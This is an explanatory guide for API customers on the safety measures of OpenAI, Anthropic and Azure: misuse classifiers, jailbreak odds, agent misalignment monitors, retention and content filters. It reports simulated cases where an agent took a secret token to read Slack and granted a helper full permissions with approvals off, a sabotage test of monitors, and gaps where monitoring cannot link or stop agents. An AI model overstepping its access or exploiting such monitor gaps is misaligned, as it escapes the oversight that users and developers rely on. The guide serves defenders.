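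The real-time filters are language models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers, and block dangerous information before the user receives it. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers after the conversation, which can take longer and use more computing power because nobody is waiting for a reply. They run too late to block an answer, but they can find a jailbreak that the real-time filters missed. Anthropic says it can often adjust the real-time filters to deal with such a weakness within one to ten days.

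The company tested an earlier version in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four answered all eight. Those four spent at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Their answers tended to be less detailed than those of a model without safeguards, which scored higher on seven of the eight questions. The gap may exist partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

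These results are encouraging, but they come from different filters than the ones Anthropic's customers received. Anthropic warned that the production classifiers might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms. It also claimed less protection against attackers who need only a small amount of help.

Anthropic doesn't say in its safeguards plan whether the Claude apps and the API have the same filters, but it seems to run filters on the API. It exempts some vetted customers from the filters, and it pays outside firms to watch for stolen API keys, particularly those of exempt organisations. Those keys would be especially valuable only if ordinary keys gave access to a filtered model.

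The apps probably have the filters as well, since Anthropic plans to block these uses in general and mentions no exception for consumers. But that doesn't show that the apps and the API use the same classifiers with the same thresholds. Anthropic's more recent description of the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't settle this, because Anthropic doesn't specify any routes there. An API customer who needs to know that the filters are the same has to ask for written confirmation.

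### What an API customer may have to add

The weapons and cyber filters are much narrower than what most people mean by content moderation. If a user of a homework app writes abusive messages about a classmate, OpenAI's first-tier classifier should find nothing about hacking or biology, so the conversation won't reach the safety reasoner. Astra may still refuse because of its training. If it doesn't, neither the misuse stack described above nor Anthropic's weapons classifiers would stop the abuse.

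OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests that API customers use the company's free Moderation API, a separate service for detecting unsafe content, or build their own filter. Customers can also request moderation scores when they generate text through the Responses API or Chat Completions. A score protects people only if the customer's software acts on it, for example by hiding the message or sending it to a member of staff.

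Leaving this choice to customers lets each one set rules that suit its users. But a customer who reads about OpenAI's real-time filters may assume that general moderation is included. Before launch, the customer should list the kinds of content it wants to stop and check that a safeguard covers each one.

### How much a second filter helps

Whether a classifier runs on a particular route affects how many jailbreaks succeed. Astra refused 91.5% of the deliberately difficult cyber jailbreaks when OpenAI tested it without other safeguards, so 8.5% got through. If a classifier stopped 90% of those, a figure assumed here for easy arithmetic, 0.85% would get past both layers.

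If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten attempts, that is about 59% with refusals alone and 8% with the classifier added.

| Safeguards | Success per attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals only | 8.5% | 59% |
| Refusals, plus a classifier that stops 90% of what gets through | 0.85% | 8% |
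| Refusals, plus a classifier that stops 50% of what gets through | 4.25% | 35% |

The first row is also the one to use for planning when a customer can't confirm that a classifier runs on its route. Even that row is uncertain, because OpenAI's 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, which puts the ten-attempt figure between 44% and 71%.

The third row allows for the possibility that Astra and the classifier miss the same requests. A classifier might stop 90% of harmful requests overall but a much smaller share of those that get past Astra, because these are the best disguised. For example, a request hidden inside a harmless-looking programming task could get past both systems for the same reason. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the classifier also stops 90% of the requests that get past Astra.

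OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. But when it ran automated searches for attacks on the model and its safeguards together, it found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. Its attackers had an advantage because they could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safety policies, but the result shows that one attack can defeat several layers.

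Attempts aren't independent either, which can raise or lower the result. If 8.5% of attackers had a prompt that always worked and the rest had prompts that never did, ten attempts would still succeed for only 8.5% of attackers, because repeating a failed prompt achieves nothing. But real attackers learn from their failures. In Anthropic's challenge, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question, so ten attempts would have been a poor guide to their eventual chances. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it until the company notices.

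One OpenAI test measures resistance to repeated attempts more directly. Automated attackers converse with the model and adapt after each answer, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Astra did better on this test than earlier models. OpenAI left the production filters off in this test too, so the result can replace only the first of the three rows in the calculation.

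These percentages don't estimate how often cyber misuse succeeds in ChatGPT or on the API. The test prompts all came from attacker programs, while real traffic contains mostly harmless requests and many clumsy attacks. Account enforcement could also stop an attacker before the tenth attempt, which is more likely if all ten come from one ChatGPT account than if they are spread across several companies' apps.

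These figures also apply to only one model. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the same cyber jailbreaks, which gives about a 90% chance of at least one success in ten attempts without a classifier and 18% with the assumed one. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI calls its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also needs a new calculation, because the 91.5% figure may not hold for customers who upgrade. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

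## Checking which endpoints monitor an agent's actions

Misuse filters target people who want harmful help from a model, but an AI agent can also do damage when its user asked for nothing harmful. In one simulated coding task, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the service's settings, found a secret token and used it to read Slack messages under the service's identity. OpenAI's monitor flagged this as serious because the user had not clearly allowed Astra to take the token.

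When OpenAI released Astra, it began running a similar misalignment monitor on its customers' agents. A customer's protection depends on the endpoint and, on the Responses API, also on how the customer's software tracks a conversation.

### What the monitor does

The monitor reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It looks for signs that the agent is going beyond its instructions, such as transferring sensitive data or deleting files that the user wanted to keep. It needs the conversation because whether an action is authorised depends on the task. For example, there would have been nothing to flag if the user had told Astra to use the Slack token.

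This context helped considerably in an OpenAI test where the company told Astra to carry out a hidden sabotage task while doing ordinary coding work in an isolated copy of OpenAI's systems. Monitors that could see Astra's actions caught much more than monitors that saw only its reasoning, and a specialised monitor that saw everything missed almost nothing. OpenAI's internal production system rated urgency less reliably, and Astra sometimes avoided the top priority rating, which alerts the security team immediately. A similar mistake by the external monitor could leave an agent running, because that monitor pauses a conversation only when it detects a potentially high-severity problem.

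The monitor runs alongside the agent, which acts without waiting for the monitor's result. In the Slack example, Astra could have finished reading the messages before a monitor produced a result. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for API customers, warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions.

Some actions also continue to have effects after the agent stops. In another simulated task, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. OpenAI reports that Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected services, turned off approval for individual actions, then published and scheduled it. If a monitor ended the conversation at that point, the helper would presumably still run every hour until someone removed it.

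OpenAI therefore tells customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. An approval step can prevent the first harmful action, while the monitor may only limit what follows. The monitor can also interrupt legitimate work, which OpenAI says can include long-running agent tasks. A flag is a reason to check the agent's work, but it doesn't prove that the agent or the user did anything wrong.

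### What happens on each route

When a task pauses in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to open an explanation, compare it with what they wanted and let the agent continue. OpenAI's help article *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. If they resume it, the monitor stays on and can pause the task again. In some cases, such as on mobile or for requests under zero data retention, OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation and the user can't resume the chat.

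On the API, the customer's software receives a `misalignment_policy_violation` error, and OpenAI provides no general way to resume the conversation. The software should stop sending out actions and not retry the task automatically. This matters because the software often runs the agent's tools itself, and OpenAI can refuse the next request but can't stop a command that the customer's server has already started. If the software streams answers, the error can also come after the user has seen part of one.

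OpenAI can stop an agent on the API automatically only if it can tell which requests belong to the same conversation. An agent's task usually involves many requests. Astra asks for a tool, such as a mailbox search, and the customer's software runs the search and sends the result back in the next request. According to OpenAI, any of three features lets the monitor recognise that one request continues another:

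- **Persisted reasoning** keeps the model's reasoning available for later requests.
- **WebSockets** keep a connection open between the customer's software and OpenAI.
- **Compaction** shortens a long conversation so that the agent can keep working.

The system card mentions only the first two, so a customer who relied on it alone could wrongly conclude that an agent using compaction had no automatic stop.

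Without any of these features, the monitor still checks Responses API requests and can send alerts, but it can't connect the requests into one complete record or pause the conversation automatically. For example, an agent might copy a customer list and email it to a stranger several requests later, which is harder to detect if the monitor can't link the two steps. Even if the monitor detects the problem, the agent can keep working until the customer intervenes. The monitor that got a nearly perfect result in the sabotage test had the full record, so that result is little evidence of how well a monitor works without one.

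| Route | Does the monitor check it? | Can OpenAI stop the agent automatically? | Can the user resume? | Where can alerts go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, after a review | Workspace webhook |
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or compaction | Yes | Yes | No general way | API project webhook |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes, according to the card and API documentation | No | Nothing to resume | API project webhook |
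| Chat Completions | No | No | Nothing to resume | None from this monitor |

The third row is less certain than the others. In its help article, OpenAI says the monitor checks Responses API requests that use one of the three features, and doesn't mention other requests. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of API changes, refers only to "supported" Responses API requests. The card and the technical documentation describe monitoring without automatic stopping in more detail, so they are probably right. A customer that depends on those alerts should still ask OpenAI to confirm this.

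### Setting up the alerts

A webhook is an automatic message to a server that the customer runs. OpenAI lets API customers set one up for each project, and an owner of an eligible ChatGPT or Codex workspace can set up another for activity there. Codex alerts go through the API project when an engineer uses an API key, and through the workspace when the engineer signs in with a ChatGPT account. A company that uses both needs both webhooks, or its security team will miss some alerts.

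The first message contains little more than an identification number, which the customer's software uses to retrieve the alert. The alert may give a general category of concern, but privacy restrictions can leave even that blank, so the customer needs its own records of what the agent did. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history and that setting up a webhook does not turn on automatic stopping.

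The `request_paused` field in an alert shows whether OpenAI successfully registered a block. Even when its value is "true", the agent may still be running, so the customer has to check its own systems. A company that runs agents overnight should therefore have someone on call, or software that halts the agent's tools when an alert arrives.

### Does "all tool-using inference" include Chat Completions?

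OpenAI claims to monitor "all tool-using inference" with Astra but excludes Chat Completions, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time on that endpoint. The claim would be false if Astra could use tools there with its reasoning turned off.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that Astra works in Chat Completions but can call tools only through the Responses API. Astra also has no setting that turns reasoning off. The two statements are therefore consistent if "tool-using" refers to the API's own tool-calling feature, because Astra makes no such calls in Chat Completions for the monitor to miss.

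OpenAI's stated reason wouldn't be enough for every model. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also can't combine reasoning with tools in Chat Completions, but they can call tools there when reasoning is off. The exclusion is compatible with the claim about Astra only because Astra can't call tools there without reasoning.

Monitoring still has a gap when a customer's software acts on the model's ordinary text replies. For example, a shop could ask Astra through Chat Completions whether to refund an order, and its software could issue the refund whenever the answer is yes. OpenAI might not count this as tool use, and the misalignment monitor would not check the request, even though the model's answer would trigger a payment. The shop would need its own limit on refunds or an employee to approve them.

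For most customers with agents, the wording about monitoring matters more than the exclusion, because OpenAI can truthfully say that it monitors a request even when it can't stop the agent automatically. For example, two companies might both use Astra through the Responses API to tidy their cloud storage, one with persisted reasoning and the other with none of the three features. If both agents start deleting the wrong folders and the monitor detects it, OpenAI can block the first agent from continuing. The second agent can keep deleting, and its company may get an alert, but only if it has set up a webhook.

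### How a customer could lose the monitor

A customer might stay on Chat Completions because it has already built its product on it. When GPT-5 was current, VentureBeat quoted an explanation that the Responses API can keep a model's reasoning between tool calls, but that developers with software built around Chat Completions find it hard to switch. To move its existing tools to Astra, such a customer has to rewrite that part of its product for the Responses API, not just change the model's name. Otherwise, it has to choose a model that still supports tools on Chat Completions.

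GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off would avoid the rewrite, but the customer's agent would then use tools on an endpoint that the monitor doesn't cover. Moving Sol to the Responses API might not fix this, because OpenAI introduced the external monitor with Astra, while Sol and Luna have the older GPT-5.6 safeguards. OpenAI's help article also describes the monitor as applying to "Astra models". Sol and Luna therefore probably don't have it on any endpoint. A customer who switches from Astra to save money should assume they will lose this protection unless OpenAI confirms otherwise.

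The article doesn't list which versions count as "Astra models", so a customer who upgrades to a later version should check that both the monitor and automatic stopping apply to it.

### What changed after launch

OpenAI's changelog shows no change to which endpoints the monitor covers between Astra's release on 3 September 2026 and 5 November 2026. OpenAI did extend the monitor to dots, where it has the same ability to intervene.

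OpenAI's Agents API, which entered public beta on 10 September, runs a customer's agent in an OpenAI-managed version of the Codex harness. The card says that the monitor covers Codex, but OpenAI's launch entry for the Agents API doesn't mention the monitor, so it is safest for a customer to record coverage as "not stated". It is safest to do the same for OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock, even though Bedrock offers a compatible Responses API endpoint.

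On 30 October, OpenAI added an automatic review that customers can turn on for eligible Agents API projects. A model approves or denies supported tool and permission requests based on the conversation and the risk involved. Unlike the misalignment monitor, this review can block an action before it happens. Customers have to pay for the extra computing. Because the review covers only certain requests, a customer whose agent can delete data or spend money should check whether it covers those actions.

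Claude and Gemini customers need Anthropic and Google to tell them which endpoints have a monitor, whether it can stop an agent, and whether it acts before or after a tool runs. Customers can't learn this from a good score on an agent test, especially as Anthropic usually runs its agent tests without its product safeguards.

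## Checking what is stored and who can review it

An abuse monitor, like the misalignment monitor, works better when it can link requests. Linking them over days or weeks requires someone to store the prompts and answers. Many customers don't want the AI developer to store them, and the storage rules differ between products and sometimes between two models on the same API.

### Why some misuse appears only across many requests

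Suppose three sessions use the same company's API key. In the first, someone asks for a summary of a hospital's public staff directory; in the second, for a friendly reminder to employees to update their passwords; and in the third, for a simple login page with a blue logo. An office manager or a web designer might want any of these, but together they could be preparation for tricking hospital staff into giving up their passwords. A classifier that checks each request separately would probably not block any of them, and a reviewer can notice the connection only if someone has kept the text.

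Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation of this kind, which Anthropic documented in September. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. The repetition is much easier to recognise than any single prompt. A stolen API key can be just as hard to spot from one request, since the main warning sign may be a change from the customer's normal use of the model.

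Without the conversation text, a reviewer might know that a classifier flagged an account 12 times but not whether the account belongs to an attacker or to a security team testing its own network. After discovering a new jailbreak, the AI developer also can't search last week's conversations for other people who used it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for all API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Some API features also store "application state", the data they need to work. The Responses API stores its responses for at least 30 days by default, so a copy can exist outside the abuse logs.

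Customers can apply for two stricter settings. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse logs but still lets features store data (Microsoft uses the same name for its own arrangement on Azure). Zero data retention (ZDR) also keeps prompts and responses out of the logs, and it prevents the Responses API and Chat Completions from storing responses even if the customer's software requests storage.

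Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover every OpenAI endpoint. The endpoints for files and fine-tuning aren't eligible, for example, and neither is the Agents API, which keeps application state until the customer deletes it. A clinic with ZDR could therefore leave patient records on OpenAI's servers by uploading them as files. Even on eligible endpoints, OpenAI may hold encrypted cache data on its processors for up to 24 hours. If an agent sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply.

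OpenAI also scans images and files for child sexual abuse material. If it detects a possible case, it keeps the image for manual review, whatever the customer's retention setting.

A less obvious exception allows OpenAI to withdraw ZDR for a particular model and customer after giving written notice. It can then use either of two arrangements:

- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing** keeps content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure for automated review. Staff can't read it unless the law requires them to.
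- **Safety Retention** lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag, and lets staff read it. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

A customer with a ZDR agreement should therefore check whether OpenAI has sent it a notice about the model it plans to use.

These rules apply to the API. ZDR has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* points to retention policies for ChatGPT Enterprise, Business and Edu workspaces. An employer should check its own workspace's policy, because an API agreement may not cover that workspace.

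Anthropic keeps conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including those in Claude Code, and applies standard retention to chats in Claude Enterprise. Eligible organisations can use zero data retention (ZDR) with most Claude models through the API, or with Claude Code through an Enterprise plan, but the Fable and Mythos models have a stricter rule.

| Product or setting | What the AI developer keeps | Who at the AI developer can review it |
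|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Depends on the plan's data settings; no ZDR | Check the consumer privacy policy |
| ChatGPT business workspaces | Depends on the workspace's policy | Check the contract |
| OpenAI API, default | Abuse logs for up to 30 days, plus stored application state | Software, and staff in some cases |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | No prompts or answers after processing, with exceptions | Staff, but only for images flagged as possible child abuse |
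| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Conversations; no ZDR | Check the consumer privacy policy |
| Claude Enterprise chat | Conversations, under standard retention | Check the contract |
| Claude API, most models | Depends on the customer's settings; ZDR for eligible customers | Check the contract |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos | Prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default | Software, and approved staff if it flags something |

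For Fable and Mythos, Anthropic says its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter. Anthropic describes these limits for organisations that previously had ZDR, so the same limits may not apply to Free or Pro accounts.

### What ZDR changes besides storage

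Zero data retention (ZDR) removes evidence that a reviewer could use later, but it can also add a safeguard. OpenAI runs an extra check on ZDR customers' cyber requests, which can block a request immediately, sometimes partway through a streamed answer.

Safeguards for a ZDR customer may therefore be stronger against a single suspicious request but weaker against a pattern that develops slowly over several requests. The extra check would probably miss all three requests about the hospital. It could also interrupt a security company's legitimate work more often. The company might seek approval through a trusted access programme, but it would have to arrange ZDR separately.

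OpenAI can still suspend ZDR customers after repeated suspicious activity, so it presumably keeps some record of how often its classifiers have flagged a customer, even though it discards the text. A customer whose rules forbid any record derived from its prompts should ask what these records contain and how long OpenAI keeps them.

ZDR also leaves OpenAI's administrative audit logs unchanged. These record events such as changes to users, API keys and settings. If someone steals a key, the logs might help the customer find out when it was created, but they don't contain the thief's prompts. The customer can recover those only if it kept its own copy.

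### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, acknowledged that the company's existing systems compatible with zero data retention judged each interaction separately. It announced Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems look for longer patterns by comparing related interactions, without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text.

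For a customer with ZDR, the prompts and answers stay in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's software analyses them either there or after retrieving them; it is unclear from the announcement which. In August, OpenAI was also developing an option that would keep the content on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys.

When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity and can use them to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. To appeal, the customer can send OpenAI relevant material. This could be awkward for a law firm, which might have to show OpenAI part of a confidential document to prove that a flag was wrong.

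OpenAI promised a technical white paper and the start of a rollout in September. Its API documentation now refers customers to an appendix of the white paper, so OpenAI has produced it. The documentation also lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as available. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) that the rollout began in September.

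The system has therefore launched, but some ZDR customers may not have it, because they must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. Until OpenAI confirms otherwise, a customer that has an older ZDR agreement and hasn't met these requirements should assume that OpenAI still checks its requests one at a time.

The name also appears in Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, one of the arrangements OpenAI can impose when it withdraws ZDR. Under this arrangement, OpenAI stores the content on its own infrastructure. The main documentation describes the logs as encrypted but doesn't specify who holds the keys, so customers should check the white paper's appendix or ask.

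Private Safety Processing doesn't hide a prompt from OpenAI's systems while the model is answering it, but a newer feature, Private Inference, is supposed to. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) explains that prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. OpenAI began testing the feature with a small group of customers on 25 November, so most businesses can't yet rely on it.

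### Which frontier models require retention

In its August announcement, OpenAI said that some recent frontier models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring. OpenAI didn't name the models, but Anthropic's Fable and Mythos fit the description.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models whose prompts and answers must be retained: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic designated in June 2026, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each. Anthropic keeps this data for at least 30 days and then deletes it automatically, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it longer. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't on the list, so a business that needs ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) may be able to use that model instead.

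Anthropic doesn't offer ZDR in any API workspace or Claude Enterprise organisation where people can use a covered model. A hospital that turns on Fable in its existing workspace would therefore lose ZDR for the other Claude models there too. It can avoid this by creating a separate workspace for Fable, since its other workspaces can keep ZDR.

The rule also applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, since the extra retention and review policies apply wherever Anthropic's covered models are available (AWS, 2026). The data stays with the host on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, while Anthropic handles it on Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service. According to the launch notice, reposted by HKU SPACE as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, AWS's own staff may carry out the safety review for Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, and AWS doesn't have to share the prompts with Anthropic.

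Anthropic has made a temporary exception that lets eligible businesses use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal applications while it introduces a replacement. Anthropic's usage rules and real-time classifiers still apply, and it can withdraw the exception. On AWS, the launch notice for Fable 5.1 gives an end date of 31 December 2026.

The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened to eligible customers in a public beta on 23 November. Customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can do so in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that software periodically scans the stored data for about 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a possible attack, it alerts the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't open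 the conversations.

The alert, called a Safety Case, gives the type of harm and the IDs of the conversations involved. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reads the conversations and reports back to Anthropic. The customer therefore needs people who can investigate the alerts.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* equates the privacy of this system with that of ZDR. The two may be equivalent for a bank whose main concern is who can see its data, but not for an organisation that must delete the text immediately, because a copy exists for 30 days and software reads it. A thief or a court could also seek that copy from the customer.

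Who can see the data depends on the customer's settings. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A company that is told its supplier "uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards" should ask which of these the supplier has turned on.

It should also ask which access route the supplier uses. In September, Anthropic planned to support its API, Claude Enterprise, Microsoft Foundry and the other clouds. Help Net Security's November report lists the Claude Platform (Anthropic's own API service), Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Foundry still to come. The report doesn't mention Claude Enterprise.

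OpenAI differs mainly in its default. It still offers zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models but can withdraw it from particular customers, while Anthropic requires retention for Fable and Mythos unless a customer qualifies for an exception. With either company, a business needs written confirmation of the retention terms for the exact model it will use.

### Should companies keep the data?

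The privacy argument for ZDR is strongest for organisations that hold other people's sensitive information. Some of Anthropic's customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or confidential financial information. If Anthropic stores that material, a customer may have to notify its own clients and change its contracts. Deleting the data also protects people whose information appears in a prompt but who never agreed to send it to an AI developer.

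The examples of stolen keys and repeated jailbreak attempts, however, support Anthropic's case for keeping records. Anthropic also accepted a commercial risk. According to Metz, it warned in a report that retention would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

But these examples don't show that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" without explaining why it chose 30 days. Anthropic also didn't specify how long a period of traffic its software would compare at once. An attacker who spreads requests over a longer period might escape detection.

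OpenAI and Anthropic also didn't say in their announcements how many more attacks they catch by comparing interactions. That figure would help customers judge the trade-off. For example, if the companies could catch nearly as much misuse with a week of data as with a month, the case for keeping it for 30 days would be much weaker.

Storing data under the customer's control seems to be a better compromise than either deleting it immediately or keeping a large archive at the AI developer. Software can still look for patterns, and the people who investigate are already allowed to see the data. But customers have to do more of the work. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point about ZDR in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that the job of investigating moves to the customer. A large bank probably has a team that can do it, but a small company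 may not.

The arrangement also relies on the customer's honesty. An employer has good reason to investigate an employee who is secretly using a model to plan an attack, but if the company's managers are behind the attack, they will receive the alert and control the evidence. OpenAI or Anthropic could still restrict the account but would have to decide without reading the conversations.

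## Checking models hosted on Microsoft Azure

When a company uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft Foundry, the part of Azure where Microsoft sells AI models, its prompts don't go to OpenAI. Microsoft runs the model, filters the text, reviews suspected abuse and decides whether to suspend the customer, so the customer has to check Microsoft's documents as well as OpenAI's. Microsoft also offers Claude in Foundry, but Anthropic does most of these jobs for Claude models.

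### Is Astra available on Azure?

Readers should confirm that a cloud host offers a model before tracing a safety claim to that host. Press accounts of Astra's launch could mislead them, since InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions AWS but not Azure. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* names both, as does OpenAI's launch page.

Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra through a limited access programme on 3 September 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as updated on 14 September, says the model is available to all Foundry customers. Customers can also get the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which Microsoft made generally available on 17 November.

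### Who runs each safeguard

Microsoft hosts and sells OpenAI's models directly, as part of a group it calls Azure Direct Models. In its data documentation, Microsoft says that OpenAI can't access customers' prompts or answers and that the models don't interact with OpenAI's services. OpenAI therefore can't connect an Azure user's requests to the same person's ChatGPT account.

Astra's trained refusals should carry over to Azure. Microsoft said in a December 2025 FAQ that Azure customers run "the same models as OpenAI". The FAQ predates Astra, but it is a reasonable basis for applying OpenAI's model-only test scores to Azure. Those scores don't cover fine-tuned models, but Microsoft tests these for harmful responses and records whether each one is fit to deploy.

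Microsoft developed Azure's content filters and abuse monitoring itself. The term "content filtering" in Azure's documentation refers to Microsoft's system, not to OpenAI's misuse classifiers.

### The default filters

Microsoft applies default filters to all its Azure OpenAI models except Whisper, which transcribes speech. These were the settings for text models in June 2026:

| Type of content | What Microsoft checks | Default threshold |
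|---|---|---|
| Hate and fairness | Prompts and answers | Medium |
| Violence | Prompts and answers | Medium |
| Sexual content | Prompts and answers | Medium |
| Self-harm | Prompts and answers | Medium |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts | No severity scale |
| Protected text | Answers | No severity scale |
| Protected code | Answers | No severity scale |

The first four filters rate content as safe, low, medium or high severity. The default setting allows low-severity content and blocks high-severity content. It should also block medium-severity content, but Microsoft says the filter stops content that "exceeds" the threshold, so customers who depend on this would need to test it. The other three filters give a yes-or-no result. "Protected" text and code means known material, such as existing source code, that the model might reproduce.

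Azure's default filters provide more general moderation than OpenAI's misuse filters do. Microsoft rates bullying as medium severity, so the defaults should catch the homework-app user's abusive messages without the customer adding anything.

But none of the default categories is specifically for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The violence filter covers some related requests, including instructions for attacks on infrastructure that could cause mass harm. It would probably block a request for help bombing a hospital, but it is less likely to block a request for code to break into the hospital's network, because the text may not mention violence.

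If the attacker disguises that request, the jailbreak filter might detect the disguise, but it checks only prompts. If it misses the attack and Astra writes the code, none of the default filters is designed to detect a working exploit in the answer.

Microsoft trained and tested the four severity filters in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. They may work less well in other languages, so a company serving users in Turkish or Hindi should run its own tests.

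A customer can check that the filters are on by sending text that should trigger them. A blocked prompt returns an error with the code `content_filter`. A blocked answer can instead return the normal success code, 200, with a field that gives `content_filter` as the reason the answer ended. Software that checks only for errors could therefore show a user an incomplete answer without explaining why.

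### What customers can change

Any customer can adjust the severity thresholds, according to Microsoft's access rules as of June 2026. A children's app might block even low-severity violence, while a crime novelist's writing tool might block only the most severe. Knowing that a product uses Azure is therefore not enough to know how strict its filters are.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only customers and partners who are managed by a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme can apply, and they must meet further requirements. A small company that signed up online may not qualify.

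The rule is less clear for the jailbreak and protected-material filters, which are on by default. Microsoft describes them as optional, so a customer may be able to switch them off without approval. Customers have a financial reason to keep the protected-code filter on, because Microsoft promises to defend them against some copyright claims over a model's output but may require them to use this filter.

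A large company can also stop its own teams from weakening the safeguards, because Microsoft lets organisations set minimum controls for every model deployment in a subscription (Azure's account unit for billing and access). That minimum may be looser than Azure's defaults, so someone buying software from such a company should ask for the settings on the deployment the software uses.

### How Microsoft looks for abuse

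Abuse monitoring looks for repeated misuse rather than judging a single answer. As Microsoft described the process in July 2025, classifiers first label harmful prompts and answers. Other software then scores the customer's pattern of use based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise the score.

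Microsoft may send a sample of the suspicious text to a language model for review. If the result is too uncertain or the review isn't available, an authorised employee may read the text. For resources in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located there. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

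This process may miss the earlier example of three harmless-looking requests that together prepare an attack on hospital staff. If no classifier flags any of them, Microsoft may have no pattern to investigate. But abuse monitoring could catch some cyber misuse that the default filters miss, because Microsoft bases it on the harms in its content rules, not only on the filter categories in the table.

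Microsoft says this monitoring works at the level of an Azure resource, which is a customer's particular set-up of the service. Microsoft has a separate feature for finding individual abusive users, but it works only if the customer sends a user ID with each request. These IDs serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's safety identifiers.

It is also unclear how long Microsoft keeps text for human review. Simon (2025) pointed out in a Microsoft forum question, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, that Microsoft had removed an earlier statement that it stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Microsoft's data documentation from May 2026 doesn't give a replacement figure. Customers should ask Microsoft for the current period instead of relying on older guides that still quote 30 days.

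### Modified abuse monitoring

A law firm might not be allowed to let Microsoft's employees read its clients' documents. It can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which stops both human review of prompts and answers and their storage for that purpose. The same kinds of customer can apply to turn off filters, but that requires a separate form.

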